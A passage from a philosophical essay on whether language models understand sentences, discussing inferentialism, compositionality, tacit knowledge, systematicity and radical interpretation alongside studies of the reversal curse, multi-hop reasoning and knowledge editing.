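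Fodor and Lepore's objection is harder to answer. They treat it as non-negotiable that language is *compositional*, meaning that speakers can work out what a sentence means from its words and their arrangement. The meaning of "brown cow" comes from "brown" and "cow", but its inferential role also depends on what one believes about brown cows. Someone who thinks brown cows are dangerous will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", though not from "brown" or from "cow". Switching to probabilities doesn't help. If most cows and most brown things are harmless but the few brown cows are dangerous, the probability that a brown cow is dangerous is high, and it can't be calculated from the probabilities for cows and for brown things. So if meanings are compositional and inferential roles are not, meanings are not inferential roles. A theorist can avoid this conclusion by counting only analytic inferences,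 which are compositional, but then needs the distinction between analytic and other inferences that Quine attacked.

This objection matters more here than the puzzles about changing one's mind. Compositionality is the main reason to expect anyone to understand a sentence they have never encountered, so a theory that can't accommodate it offers little support for inferring that someone understands new sentences.

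Block offers inferentialists two replies. They can count only some inferences as part of a word's meaning, such as those that people find compelling without further reasons, or those that explain the rest of the word's use. The inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" would then not be part of the meaning. Block also denies that only analytic inferences can contribute to meaning, so Quine's attack on analyticity needn't rule out this reply. Alternatively, inferentialists can keep every inference and say that the role of "brown" already includes what it does in combination with "cow". That makes roles compositional, but only trivially, because knowing the role of "brown" would require knowing how it behaves in every combination, including new ones. Block grants that this doesn't explain how anybody understands a sentence.

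Another proposal replaces sameness of meaning with similarity. Fodor and Lepore reply that people would then only "sort of understand" new sentences, and that nobody has any idea how to make the notion work. Block concedes that no one has said what the dimensions of similarity are. David Lewis's suggestion is more definite. Suppose that three inferences are closely linked to the meaning of "if". Lewis would let a word mean "if" as long as it supports most of them, which here means any two. McGee could then reject modus ponens and still understand "if". This is close to Wikforss's view that understanding requires a reasonable set of beliefs and that many different sets will do. The drawback, as Block points out, is that more than one meaning may satisfy such a loose definition.

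Lewis's idea is good enough for the probabilistic reading of the argument, because an observer needs only agreement that some inferences are far more central to a word than others, not an exact boundary. A model that misses one central inference about "capital" may still understand the word, but it probably doesn't if it misses most of them. The theory therefore gives premise 3 some support for targets very close to the evidence, such as "Vienna is in Austria", but much less for remote consequences.

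### Where entailment is the wrong relation

Two of the four kinds of target cause problems even if the inferentialists are right. One is the entailed target with new words, because someone can understand a sentence without understanding everything it entails. "Vienna is the capital of Austria" entails "Vienna is the capital of Austria or ytterbium is paramagnetic", and nobody fully understands an "or" sentence without understanding both halves. If understanding a sentence required understanding everything it entails, anyone who understood the sentence about Vienna would also understand "Ytterbium is paramagnetic". Any other sentence could replace the one about ytterbium, so anyone who understood one sentence would understand every sentence. This is false, since a child can understand the sentence about Vienna without knowing any chemistry.

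Accepting the "or" sentence is not evidence that a model understands its second half. A pupil who has never heard of ytterbium can call the sentence true because the first half is true, and so can a model that follows the rule for "or".

Mathematical theorems raise the same problem as the "or" sentences. A theorem can't be false, so every sentence entails it. "Austria is in Europe" therefore entails theorems that take years of study to understand.

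A defender of premise 3 could limit it to entailed sentences that contain no new words. This removes the ytterbium case, but the premise still doesn't cover the false target, "Austria is the capital of Vienna", because correct answers are true and true sentences never entail a false one. Given what "capital" means, the evidence does entail the denial of that sentence, and one can't understand the denial without understanding the sentence denied. But this explanation depends on one sentence being part of another, so entailment alone isn't enough. The explanation also fails for "Vienna is the capital of Europe". The evidence sentences entail neither that sentence nor its denial, yet anyone who understands them will understand it, because they know all the words and have seen them arranged in this way.

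### Following, accepting and understanding

Three claims are easy to confuse: that the target follows from the evidence, that the model would accept the target, and that the model understands it. The first concerns only the sentences. The axioms of arithmetic entail every theorem that can be proved from them, but someone who accepts the axioms will never have heard of most of these theorems and may well reject a few.

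People fail to accept consequences of what they believe partly because they run out of time or make mistakes, but even a perfect reasoner can be confident of each of several sentences and not of what they jointly entail. Block notes that one can be confident of each part of a long conjunction but not of the whole. If someone gives each of 100 independent sentences a probability of 99%, the sentence that joins them all with "and" gets about 37%, even though the 100 sentences together entail it.

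A person can accept a sentence without understanding it, as the pupil does with the "or" sentence, or understand one without accepting it, as most people do with "Austria is the capital of Vienna". Experiments on whether models accept the consequences of what they have learned therefore test understanding only indirectly. They are still useful, because on an inferential theory a model that never drew any consequences would not understand anything.

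### Facts learned in one direction

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, reviews five positions on meaning in language models. He attributes to Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill the view that models have inferential meaning but not reference. On this view, a model's words stand in the right relations to one another, but nothing connects them to things. Piantadosi and Hill think the lack of reference matters less than it seems to, since many words that mean something to us don't refer to anything we could point out. Søgaard finds it odd to deny that models have at least inferential meaning. They match or beat people on tests of entailment, synonymy and analogy, and they are generally too small to have memorized all their training text. He infers that they have built something like a map of concepts, which lets them infer that buying a car is buying a vehicle. He also credits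 them with reference.

Søgaard's evidence about models' general abilities is strong. But a high average score on entailment tests doesn't show whether a particular model has drawn a particular conclusion from a sentence it accepts, and some well-known failures involve very simple conclusions.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" failed to answer questions that required "B is A". They trained GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, each written in 30 paraphrases. Thirty of the facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and thirty put the description first. Other facts appeared in both orders, to teach the model that such sentences can be reversed. When a question followed the order of training, the largest version of GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions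 and the right description for 50% of the names. When the question reversed the order, it scored 0.1% and 0%, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same data. Smaller versions and models from the Llama-1 family did no better.

GPT-4 showed a milder form of the problem with real people. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, yielding 1,573 child-parent pairs. Given the parent's name, it produced the child's only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him when asked who her son is. Berglund and colleagues are more cautious about this result because they don't know what GPT-4's training text contained.

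The same kind of model easily reverses "A is B" when the sentence is in the prompt, so it can apply the rule that identity works both ways. The failure more likely comes from training. Learning to predict the next word in "A is B" trains a model to produce B after A, but, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, it doesn't directly train the model to produce A after B.

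Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* by changing what models had to predict. They hid words in the training sentences and had the models fill them in. Some models read in both directions, while others were ordinary next-word models that saw the sentence with gaps before the complete version. The models saw only the forward sentence for each fact in the test. The table gives the percentage of reversed questions they answered correctly. Models given ordinary next-word training scored close to zero.

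| Facts | Reads both ways | Next-word model with gaps | Never has to predict A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities and relations | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The last column supports the explanation, because the benefit disappeared when the researchers hid other words but never A. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a small next-word model, with one billion parameters, to answer half of the reversed questions by changing only the training data, so the failure isn't built into this type of model.

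But a model that answers in both directions may have learned each direction as a separate fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations for a fact with those for its reverse and found them far apart. In the next-word model, a probe couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The models seemed to have stored two entries, although the researchers looked only for simple linear relationships and could have missed a more complicated link. If the entries are separate, a correct reversed answer is weaker evidence of inference than it looks, since the model may have learned the reverse directly.

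Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate storage from recall in larger models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Across the 13 models tested, reversed questions were harder than direct ones when a model had to produce the answer, but no harder when it could choose from a list. When models reasoned first, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

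Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. That seems right for the original fact, but their results don't show that the models had stored the reverse. In their example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If a question about the club lists Oasis as an option, a model can start from the name and retrieve the fact in the direction it learned. A model that reasons first can do much the same by naming bands and checking each one. So both results are compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' picture of separate entries.

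How an observer records assent makes a large difference. A model may well answer yes to "Is Mary Lee Pfeiffer the mother of Tom Cruise?", which contains both names, even though it can't complete "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". *The Future of Facts* found the same gap between confirming a fact and producing it.

### Combining two facts

"Vienna is in Europe" follows from the two evidence sentences together, because both mention Austria. Researchers call a question that requires combining two facts a two-hop question. The question is much easier if the model can write "Vienna is in Austria" before it answers, so the experiments usually make it answer immediately.

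A correct answer about Vienna would be weak evidence of understanding, because "Vienna" and "Europe" occur together in many texts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly without knowing the year, because "United States" often appears near her name. They therefore removed questions whose starting point and answer might have occurred together in the training data.

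Invented facts avoid this problem. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on such facts. The models could combine two invented facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but not when they had to answer immediately. They sometimes succeeded at answering immediately when one of the two was a real fact they already knew. This suggests that recently trained facts are harder for a model to use than facts that appeared in many contexts during training, and that experiments with invented facts may underestimate how well models use their other knowledge.

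Later models do better with real facts. The post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports a test with questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, but no model did much better than chance with four hops. Gemini's two-hop score fell to 46% when the question was not followed by the numbers from 1 to 300. These numbers are irrelevant to the question, so they presumably help by giving the model more room to calculate.

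Under controlled conditions, the ability appears late. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained from scratch and tested on birth years. Without background text, all the models answered at least 99.1% of the one-hop questions correctly. In the two-hop version, only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50%, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Training can also undo the ability. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built networks that pass the linking item from one round of processing to the next. When the networks learned to predict every word, as language models do, their two-hop accuracy rose and then fell. They could still recall both facts, but they got worse at the second hop.

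Other studies point to a similar failure. The review in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models often retrieve the linking item correctly but then don't use it in their later layers. In the Vienna example, such a model would retrieve Austria but not use it to reach Europe.

### What a failed inference counts against

Suppose a model accepts both evidence sentences but can't say which continent Vienna is on. It may not understand one of the sentences, or it may have failed to combine the two facts. An observer can find out which by putting both sentences in the prompt and letting the model reason in writing. If the model then answers correctly, it originally failed to retrieve or combine the facts, which is poor evidence that it doesn't understand the sentences. If it still can't say that Vienna is in Europe, that is much stronger evidence that it doesn't understand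 them.

Passing such a test may also be weak evidence of understanding if the test is too mechanical. In the post on two-hop questions, Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two- or three-hop questions when the prompt contained tables of all the facts and repeated the question. As the post acknowledges, a model can do this by matching strings exactly, without any knowledge of the subject. A better test would state the premises in ordinary language and vary the wording of the conclusion.

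It seems more sensible to judge understanding by whether a speaker draws the central inferences when given the premises than by whether they connect a sentence with everything else they have learned. By this standard, the reversal curse does little to weaken the claim that models understand sentences of the form "A is B". Inferentialists could insist on the stricter standard. Models would then understand less than their entailment scores suggest, but so would people, who regularly fail to put together two things they know. Berglund and colleagues mention that people also find it harder to recall sequences backwards, although they know of no human effect as stark as the one in their experiment.

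This is stronger evidence against the claim that models *believe* the sentences, if believing a sentence means letting it guide later answers. A model that gives the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions but the right description for only 0.1% of the names has at best a belief that it uses to answer some questions and not others.

The tests are also more useful for premise 2 than for premise 3. A model can accept "Vienna is the capital of Austria" for many reasons unrelated to understanding. If it then tells a traveller with a ticket to Vienna that she will need permission to enter Austria, the sentence has helped it work out something about her trip, and we have better reason to think it understood the sentence.

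## Inferring understanding from shared words and structure

Someone who understands "Vienna is the capital of Austria" also understands "Austria is the capital of Vienna". Entailment can't explain this, since the second sentence is false and doesn't follow from the first. The obvious explanation is that the person knows the words and how English puts them together. But this is a claim about how a speaker works out meanings, and a speaker could give many correct answers by some other method.

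### A language of one hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans made this point in a 1981 paper with a very small language. It has ten names, such as "John" and "Harry", and ten predicates, such as "is bald" and "is happy". Every sentence is a name followed by a predicate, so there are 100 sentences.

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, compares two theories of what a speaker of this language knows. The first, which we can call the *sentence theory*, has a hundred unrelated rules, such as one for the meaning of "John is bald" and another for the meaning of "John is happy". The second, the *word theory*, has a rule for each of the twenty words: "John" stands for John, "is bald" is true of bald things, and so on. It also has a rule for combining words, which is that a sentence is true if the predicate is true of whatever the name stands for.

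Both theories assign the same meaning to each sentence, so a speaker who understands all hundred fits both. But suppose an observer has seen her understand only ten sentences, which together use each name and each predicate once. If the word theory is true of her, she knows all twenty words and how to combine them, so she also understands the other ninety sentences. If the sentence theory is true of her, she has at least ten of the hundred rules, and may or may not have the others.

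Let w be the probability that the word theory is true of the speaker, and r the probability that a speaker with separate rules happens to have the one for the target. Once the observer has seen her understand sentences containing all the target's words, the probability that she understands the target is

w + (1 − w) × r.

For example, if w is 0.8 and r is 0.3, this comes to 0.86. The evidence sentences don't raise r, so they help only to the extent that the word theory is likely to be true.

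### Learning, losing and revising

A theory can describe what people do even if they don't know the theory. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* points out, the equations of physics describe how a cyclist rounds a corner, but the cyclist needn't know them. In the same way, both theories correctly describe the speaker's responses to the hundred sentences. Evans wanted to know what else about the speaker could make one theory right and the other wrong.

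He answered that the rules should match the speaker's internal states. If the word theory is right, a single state helps to explain how she interprets all ten sentences containing "John". Another state does the same for "is bald", and the two together explain how she interprets "John is bald". She needs twenty such states, whereas the sentence theory requires a hundred, one for each sentence. Such a rule is *tacit knowledge*. It corresponds to a single internal cause of many of her responses, though she may be unable to state it.

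Evans thought a good enough account of the brain would show which theory is right. Until we have one, we can look at which sentences a speaker learns, loses or revises together.

| What happens | If the word theory is true | If the sentence theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| She learns an eleventh name | She understands ten new sentences | She has to learn the ten sentences separately |
| An injury stops her understanding "John is bald" | She also loses the other sentences with "John", with "is bald", or both | She may still understand the other 99 |
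| She changes her mind about what "John is bald" means | Her understanding of other sentences with the same word changes to match | Nothing else need change |

Wright thinks Evans gives evidence about the brain too much weight here, because we would use the patterns of learning and loss themselves to decide which account of the brain to accept.

The last row of the table comes from Martin Davies, who refined Evans's proposal in 1987. The chapter *Interpreting Images*, which asks whether people understand new pictures the way they understand new sentences, explains his definition. Suppose the rules that give the meanings of some sentences also give the meaning of another. A speaker knows those rules tacitly only if the internal states that explain her understanding of the first sentences are enough to explain her understanding of the other. For example, whatever enables her to understand "Harry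 is sad" and "John is happy" must also be enough for her to understand "Harry is happy". This is close to premise 3 restated in terms of causes. If a speaker meets Davies's condition, premise 3 holds for any target that recombines the words of the evidence.

Davies then found a counterexample to this definition. In it, a brain has a hundred compartments, each containing a note of what one sentence means. By coincidence, notes for sentences with the same name lie in one row, and notes for sentences with the same predicate lie in one column. Nutrients reach the compartments along the rows and columns. If something blocks the "John" row, the speaker loses all ten "John" sentences together, as the word theory predicts, even though her brain contains only separate notes.

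This is a useful warning for work on language models, where researchers can easily disable part of a network and see which answers go wrong. Answers can fail together because they depend on the same supporting process, even if they don't use the same information.

Davies therefore added the condition about revision. Rewriting the note for "John is bald" has no effect on the other 99 notes, so this speaker doesn't count as tacitly knowing the word theory. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post that reviews the debate, raises the question of why there couldn't be a similar trick for revision. For example, a mechanism could copy each correction along the row or column. But if the speaker learned "Maria is bald", with a new name, she would have no note for "Maria is happy" and wouldn't understand it. So it is safer to look at learning, loss and revision together than to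 rely on any one.

### Wright's objections

Wright doubts that even perfect evidence of this kind would support the word theory, because all of it concerns causes. One could keep the hundred rules for sentences and add that a single brain state is involved in every sentence that contains "John". This would explain why the speaker loses those sentences together, without any rule about what "John" stands for. According to the blog post, the philosopher Alexander Miller replies that a theory counts as a theory of meaning as long as it has to deliver the right meanings for sentences, whatever else it contains.

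We don't need to settle this dispute to infer what a model understands. The claim about causes is enough to predict that the speaker will cope with the other ninety sentences, whether or not we describe those causes as rules about meaning. Whether coping with a sentence amounts to understanding it is a separate question that applies equally to the ten sentences already observed.

Wright also noticed that Evans mentions only twenty internal states, although the word theory has twenty-one rules. No state corresponds to the rule for combining names with predicates. Evans defines the state for "John" as a disposition to take any familiar predicate that follows "John" as describing John. A speaker with that disposition can already combine the words, so she doesn't need the twenty-first rule. One solution is to build the combining rule into the rules for the predicates. Davies holds that we could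 tell this version from the original by how a speaker revises her understanding. A speaker with a single combining rule could change her understanding of all hundred sentences by revising that rule once, whereas a speaker with a combining rule inside each predicate would need ten revisions.

How a speaker combines words matters more in the Vienna example, because the target contains the same words as the evidence. A model that knew the words but ignored their order would take "Austria is the capital of Vienna" to mean that Vienna is the capital of Austria. It might still answer every question about real capitals correctly, and only a sentence with the names reversed would reveal the mistake.

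Wright's third complaint is that Evans's definitions are circular. Evans defines knowing a name in terms of what the speaker does with predicates she knows, and knowing a predicate in terms of what she does with names she knows. Davies's definition avoids this problem because it mentions only whole sentences and the states behind them.

Wright suggests a different approach, which he illustrates with homing pigeons. To explain how a pigeon finds its way home, we could first write a program that turns what the bird can sense into a direction to fly. We would then try to find out how the bird's body carries out the program. Nobody would conclude that the pigeon *believes* the program, and the rules needn't match the pigeon's brain states one to one.

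That last feature suits neural networks, in which one rule may be spread over many units, each of which may contribute to many rules. But different programs can produce the same flights. Wright requires the program to be finite, but a list of a hundred sentences also meets that requirement. To show that a speaker of Evans's language uses twenty-one rules rather than a hundred, we would still need evidence about what causes her responses.

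Tacit knowledge still isn't a kind of belief. Wright agrees with Evans here and explains the difference with a rat that avoids a poisonous food. A person who believes that a food is poisonous might avoid it, keep it away from her family, or eat a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants, whereas the rat just avoids the food. A tacit rule for "John" is more like the rat's disposition, because it only helps the speaker understand sentences that contain "John". The blog post concludes that tacit knowledge isn't knowledge, since it has no connection with the speaker's reasons. That may be right, but a model could still have an internal cause that lets it understand ninety new sentences.

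### Whether understanding always generalizes

Two well-known claims come close to the view that anyone who understands some sentences must also understand sentences that recombine their parts. If that were true, nobody would need to study patterns of learning and loss.

According to Evans's *generality constraint*, anyone who can think that John is happy must also be able to think that John is sad, provided they have the concept of being sad. They must also be able to think that Harry is happy, provided they can think about Harry. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) explains that the constraint first appeared in Evans's posthumous 1982 book.

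Philosophers disagree about how far this extends, such as whether someone who can think that John is bald and that Vienna is a city must also be able to think that Vienna is bald. *The generality of particular thought* (2010) describes a version that covers only a reasonable range of objects and properties. It objects to two arguments for Evans's strong version and defends a weaker one.

Evans's constraint is a condition on having thoughts at all. If we accept it, and if understanding a sentence requires being able to have the thought it expresses, premise 3 holds for simple recombinations. But premise 2 becomes harder to establish. Suppose a model answers correctly about "John is happy" and "Harry is sad" but cannot interpret "Harry is happy". By Evans's standard, it never had the first two thoughts, so its correct answers did not show understanding. We would therefore need to know how the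 model handles new combinations before we could say it understood the old ones.

The other claim is that language is *systematic*. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that no native English speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who has only memorized a phrase book might. The point applies to grammar and not to vocabulary, since a person can learn the word "cat" without learning "conifer". So a speaker who understands "Vienna is the capital of Austria" should also understand "Austria is the capital of Vienna", but may not understand "Ytterbium is paramagnetic".

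Fodor and Pylyshyn presented systematicity as a fact about people that needs an explanation. They argued that the mind must build its representations out of parts, and that the neural networks then under discussion did not. If they were right about networks, we could not assume that a language model is systematic just because people are.

Systematicity is hard to state precisely even for human languages. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, takes it to mean that words of the same kind can replace one another in any sentence, and gives counterexamples for several kinds of words. English speakers say "John put his gear down" and "John stowed his gear", but not "John stowed his gear down" or "John put his gear". They can say "The basket is full" without adding what it is full of, but "John is fond" needs an "of" phrase to complete it. Johnson concludes that natural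 languages are not systematic in the usual sense of the term.

These examples weaken premise 3 less than they weaken the general claim. Johnson deliberately discusses which sentences are grammatical rather than which ones people can understand, and he notes that "The child seems sleeping" has a clear meaning although English speakers reject it. Observers of language models should therefore choose target sentences that competent speakers accept, because a model that has trouble with "John is fond" may be responding much as a person would.

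### Tacit knowledge in language models

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, though Davies thought that neural networks could not. She uses a 1990 version of his account, which sets three conditions, and illustrates them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

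The first condition is that the network's inputs and outputs stand for something. Budding thinks this condition is met because words conventionally refer to things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would disagree, because they deny that a model's outputs mean anything.

The main condition is *causal systematicity*. Inputs that share a pattern in meaning must lead to their outputs through a shared internal cause. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to the city of" should both produce "Paris" through the same component. A network that memorized each input separately might give the same answers but would fail this condition. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of network by intervening, because changing a shared component alters all the answers about the tower, while changing a memorized pair alters only one.

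Davies's remaining condition is that similar inputs share some feature that sends them to the same component. He believed that networks fail this condition because they represent a word differently in different contexts, so "coffee" has a different pattern in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the shared feature doesn't have to be identical, because language models give similar inputs similar numbers, and she thinks this is enough to send them down similar paths.

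The kind of case Evans discusses may not need the looser condition. A word's numbers are the same in every context until attention adjusts them, so two sentences that contain "coffee" start with the same numbers for that word. Budding needs the looser condition mainly for sentences that have similar meanings but use different words.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding relies on a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues to show that a model can have such common causes. They investigated where a model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the model's activations until it stopped giving the right answer, then restored them bit by bit to see which ones brought the answer back. These included some in the middle layers, in components called multilayer perceptrons, which process the numbers after the attention step.

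Meng and colleagues suggested that these components work somewhat like a dictionary. The numbers for "Eiffel Tower" are the key, and the component returns a value that represents properties of the tower, such as its location. They tested this by replacing the value so that the model would place the tower in Rome. In another example, they changed the location to Berlin, and the model then wrote that people walking to the Eiffel Tower pass the Brandenburg Gate.

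They measured the edits' *generalization* (whether the model also gives the new answer to paraphrases of the original prompt) and *specificity* (whether its answers about other things stay the same). Budding reports that generalization was high and specificity relatively high, though neither reached 100%. She regards this as compelling but preliminary evidence of a common cause. The edited model, GPT-J, is an early one, but she thinks it reasonable to expect newer models to have tacit knowledge too.

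The experiments resemble the tests that Evans and Davies proposed. Corrupting the activations makes the model lose an answer, and the edit makes it revise one. The revision is more informative, because answers that merely depend on the same component would not all change to match a new location.

However, when Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, they found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the first step had located the fact. Budding takes this to mean that the first step may not reliably find the common cause, which could also extend over several layers.

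The result may also weaken the inference from the edit itself. Suppose a model originally stored the tower's location in several places, one for each way of asking. If all the questions pass through the same component before the model answers, writing "Rome" into that component could still change every answer. The edit would then have created a common cause. It would show that the questions share a route through the network, but not that their original answers came from a single stored fact.

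A successful edit also misses some of what ought to change. If "Eiffel Tower" is the key, there is little reason to expect the new answer to a question such as "Which famous tower is in Rome?", because it doesn't contain the key. Ordinary training has a similar weakness, as the reversal curse shows.

A model can also accept a new claim without accepting its logical consequences. Davidson and colleagues' retrained models, for instance, confirmed the old answer as well as the new one. Anyone who accepts that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should reject the claim that it is in Paris, but an edit that only changes what a model writes after "The Eiffel Tower is in" doesn't guarantee that the model will reject it.

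These failures are a problem for the claim that the edited model *believes* the tower is in Rome. They matter less for tacit knowledge as Evans and Davies understood it, because a tacit rule doesn't have to interact with the rest of what a speaker thinks. A model might say the tower is in Rome, still include it when describing the Paris skyline, and understand every sentence involved.

These experiments also don't bear directly on premise 3. Meng and colleagues looked for a common cause of the model's accepting different sentences that state the same fact, whereas Evans's internal states explain how someone understands different sentences that share a word. Editing the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome changes which sentences it accepts. It shouldn't change which sentences the model understands, since a person who thinks the tower is in Rome can still understand "The Eiffel Tower is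 in Paris". If an edit changes the tower's location but not its height or age, as a precise edit should, that is evidence that the model stores the location separately. It is little evidence about whether a single state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains the name.

A more direct test would change what the name stands for. Researchers could try to make "Eiffel Tower" refer to the Brandenburg Gate, then check whether the model's answers to questions about the "Eiffel Tower" and its height, age, builder and location all changed together. If they did, that would be much better evidence for a word rule than any number of paraphrases about where the tower is.

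### Testing new combinations

An observer who can't edit a model can still test whether it understands new combinations of familiar words. Recent evidence makes it more likely that it will than Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument might suggest. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports four experiments in which language models had to discover hidden logical rules. The models could form hypotheses by combining logical concepts, then apply and revise those hypotheses as evidence came in. They also matched the way people learned the rules better than symbolic models with built-in logical concepts did.

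This is a good answer to the claim that a neural network can't combine concepts at all, but it doesn't show that models can combine any words they know. Logical words such as "and" and "not" are very common in training text, so a model has seen far more examples of how they combine than of how rare names or technical terms do. The experiments also compared the behaviour of models and people, and similar behaviour can have different causes.

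The number of possible sentences is another reason to doubt that models rely entirely on a separate rule for each sentence. A thousand names, a thousand verbs and another thousand names produce a billion sentences of the form "John loves Mary". A training text of trillions of words could contain them all, but real text repeats the common ones and leaves out many of the odd ones. A model that handled the missing sentences sensibly could not have memorized them. It could still store very common sentences whole and work out the rest from their words.

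That possibility affects which evidence sentences are worth collecting. "Vienna is the capital of Austria" must be among the most common sentences about either place, and a model could have a separate rule for it even if it handles most sentences word by word. The model's understanding of that sentence would then be weak evidence of how it handles the same words in other sentences.

Suppose an observer tests ten new targets, and that a model with word rules always passes, while a model with separate rules for sentences passes each test with probability r. If the tests are independent, ten successes multiply the odds in favour of word rules by 1/r¹⁰. For familiar targets, r might be 0.9, and the odds would rise only about threefold. If the targets were unusual enough to lower r to 0.3, the odds would rise about 170,000-fold. In practice the tests would not be fully independent, so the second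 figure is too high, but the difference is still very large.

An observer can make sure that a sentence is new to a model by inventing the names in it. For example, the observer could tell the model that Plint is the capital of Zorvia, then ask which of the two would be a city if Zorvia were the capital of Plint. The right answer is Zorvia. A model that ignored word order, or just repeated what it had been told, would answer Plint. The model only has to work out what would have to be the case for the false sentence to be true, without accepting it.

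## Why the same assents fit several interpretations

An observer can learn a good deal about whether a model has a separate rule for each sentence by asking it about new combinations of words. But however many sentences the observer tries, one can always describe a speaker who would give the same answers but understand the remaining sentences differently, or not at all. Philosophers have described several such speakers. Some of these cases make no practical difference to the inference from evidence sentences to a target sentence, but others undermine it.

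### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) argued that we can compare what people's words mean only by how those people are disposed to respond to things others can also observe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his best-known example, in which a linguist meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker assents when there is a rabbit and dissents when there is an owl.

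But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, such as its ear. If "gavagai" meant that, the speaker would assent and dissent on the same occasions. The linguist might point to the ear and then to the foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. This would help only if the linguist had correctly translated "is the same as", which might instead mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Noam Chomsky objected that the evidence for any scientific theory also fits rival theories, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about things like trees. Quine replied that translation is less settled than science, because rival translations would remain even after we had settled all the physical facts.

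Quine's student Donald Davidson gave an example about Rome, adapted here to Vienna. Suppose that "Vienna" refers to the area 100 miles south of Vienna, and that "is the capital of Austria" is true of whatever lies 100 miles south of Austria's capital. "Vienna is the capital of Austria" is true on this interpretation, as it is on the ordinary one. If we shift all the other names and predicates to match, the same assents and dissents will fit both interpretations. Davidson thought this was harmless, like being able to give a temperature in Fahrenheit or centigrade.

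He seems to be right about premise 3. The two interpretations disagree about what the words refer to, but both give a meaning to every sentence, including the target, and we would expect the same answers on either one. A model that can handle "Austria is the capital of Vienna" on one interpretation can therefore handle it on the other. A referentialist, who thinks that understanding requires knowing truth conditions, may still want to know which interpretation is correct. But the same puzzle arises for human speakers, so it gives no special reason to doubt that models understand.

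### Trading meaning against belief

Davidson's other kind of case is more troublesome. A person accepts a sentence partly because of what it means to them and partly because of what they believe. Someone who knew either the meaning or the belief could work out the other, but an interpreter who starts from scratch knows neither. Ellis's *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes how Davidson proposed to work out both. The interpreter first notes which sentences the speaker accepts, and in what circumstances. She then works out what the sentences mean by assuming that the speaker mostly shares her beliefs, an assumption philosophers call the *principle of charity*. Where this would make the speaker's behaviour irrational, she goes back and attributes some mistaken beliefs to the speaker.

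Suppose a model accepts three sentences containing the word "capital". One interpreter takes the word to mean seat of government, and another takes it to mean largest city.

| Sentence the model accepts | Belief if "capital" means seat of government | Belief if "capital" means largest city |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna is the capital of Austria | True | True |
| Paris is the capital of France | True | True |
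| Canberra is the capital of Australia | True | False, since Sydney is larger |

The sentences about Vienna and Paris fit both interpretations equally well. The sentence about Canberra doesn't refute the second interpreter, who can say that the model is wrong about Canberra's size. If the model also accepts "Sydney is the largest city in Australia", the second interpreter can say that the model means something unusual by "largest". An interpreter can always make up for a change in the beliefs they attribute to the model by changing the meanings they attribute to its words, but the interpretation becomes less and less believable.

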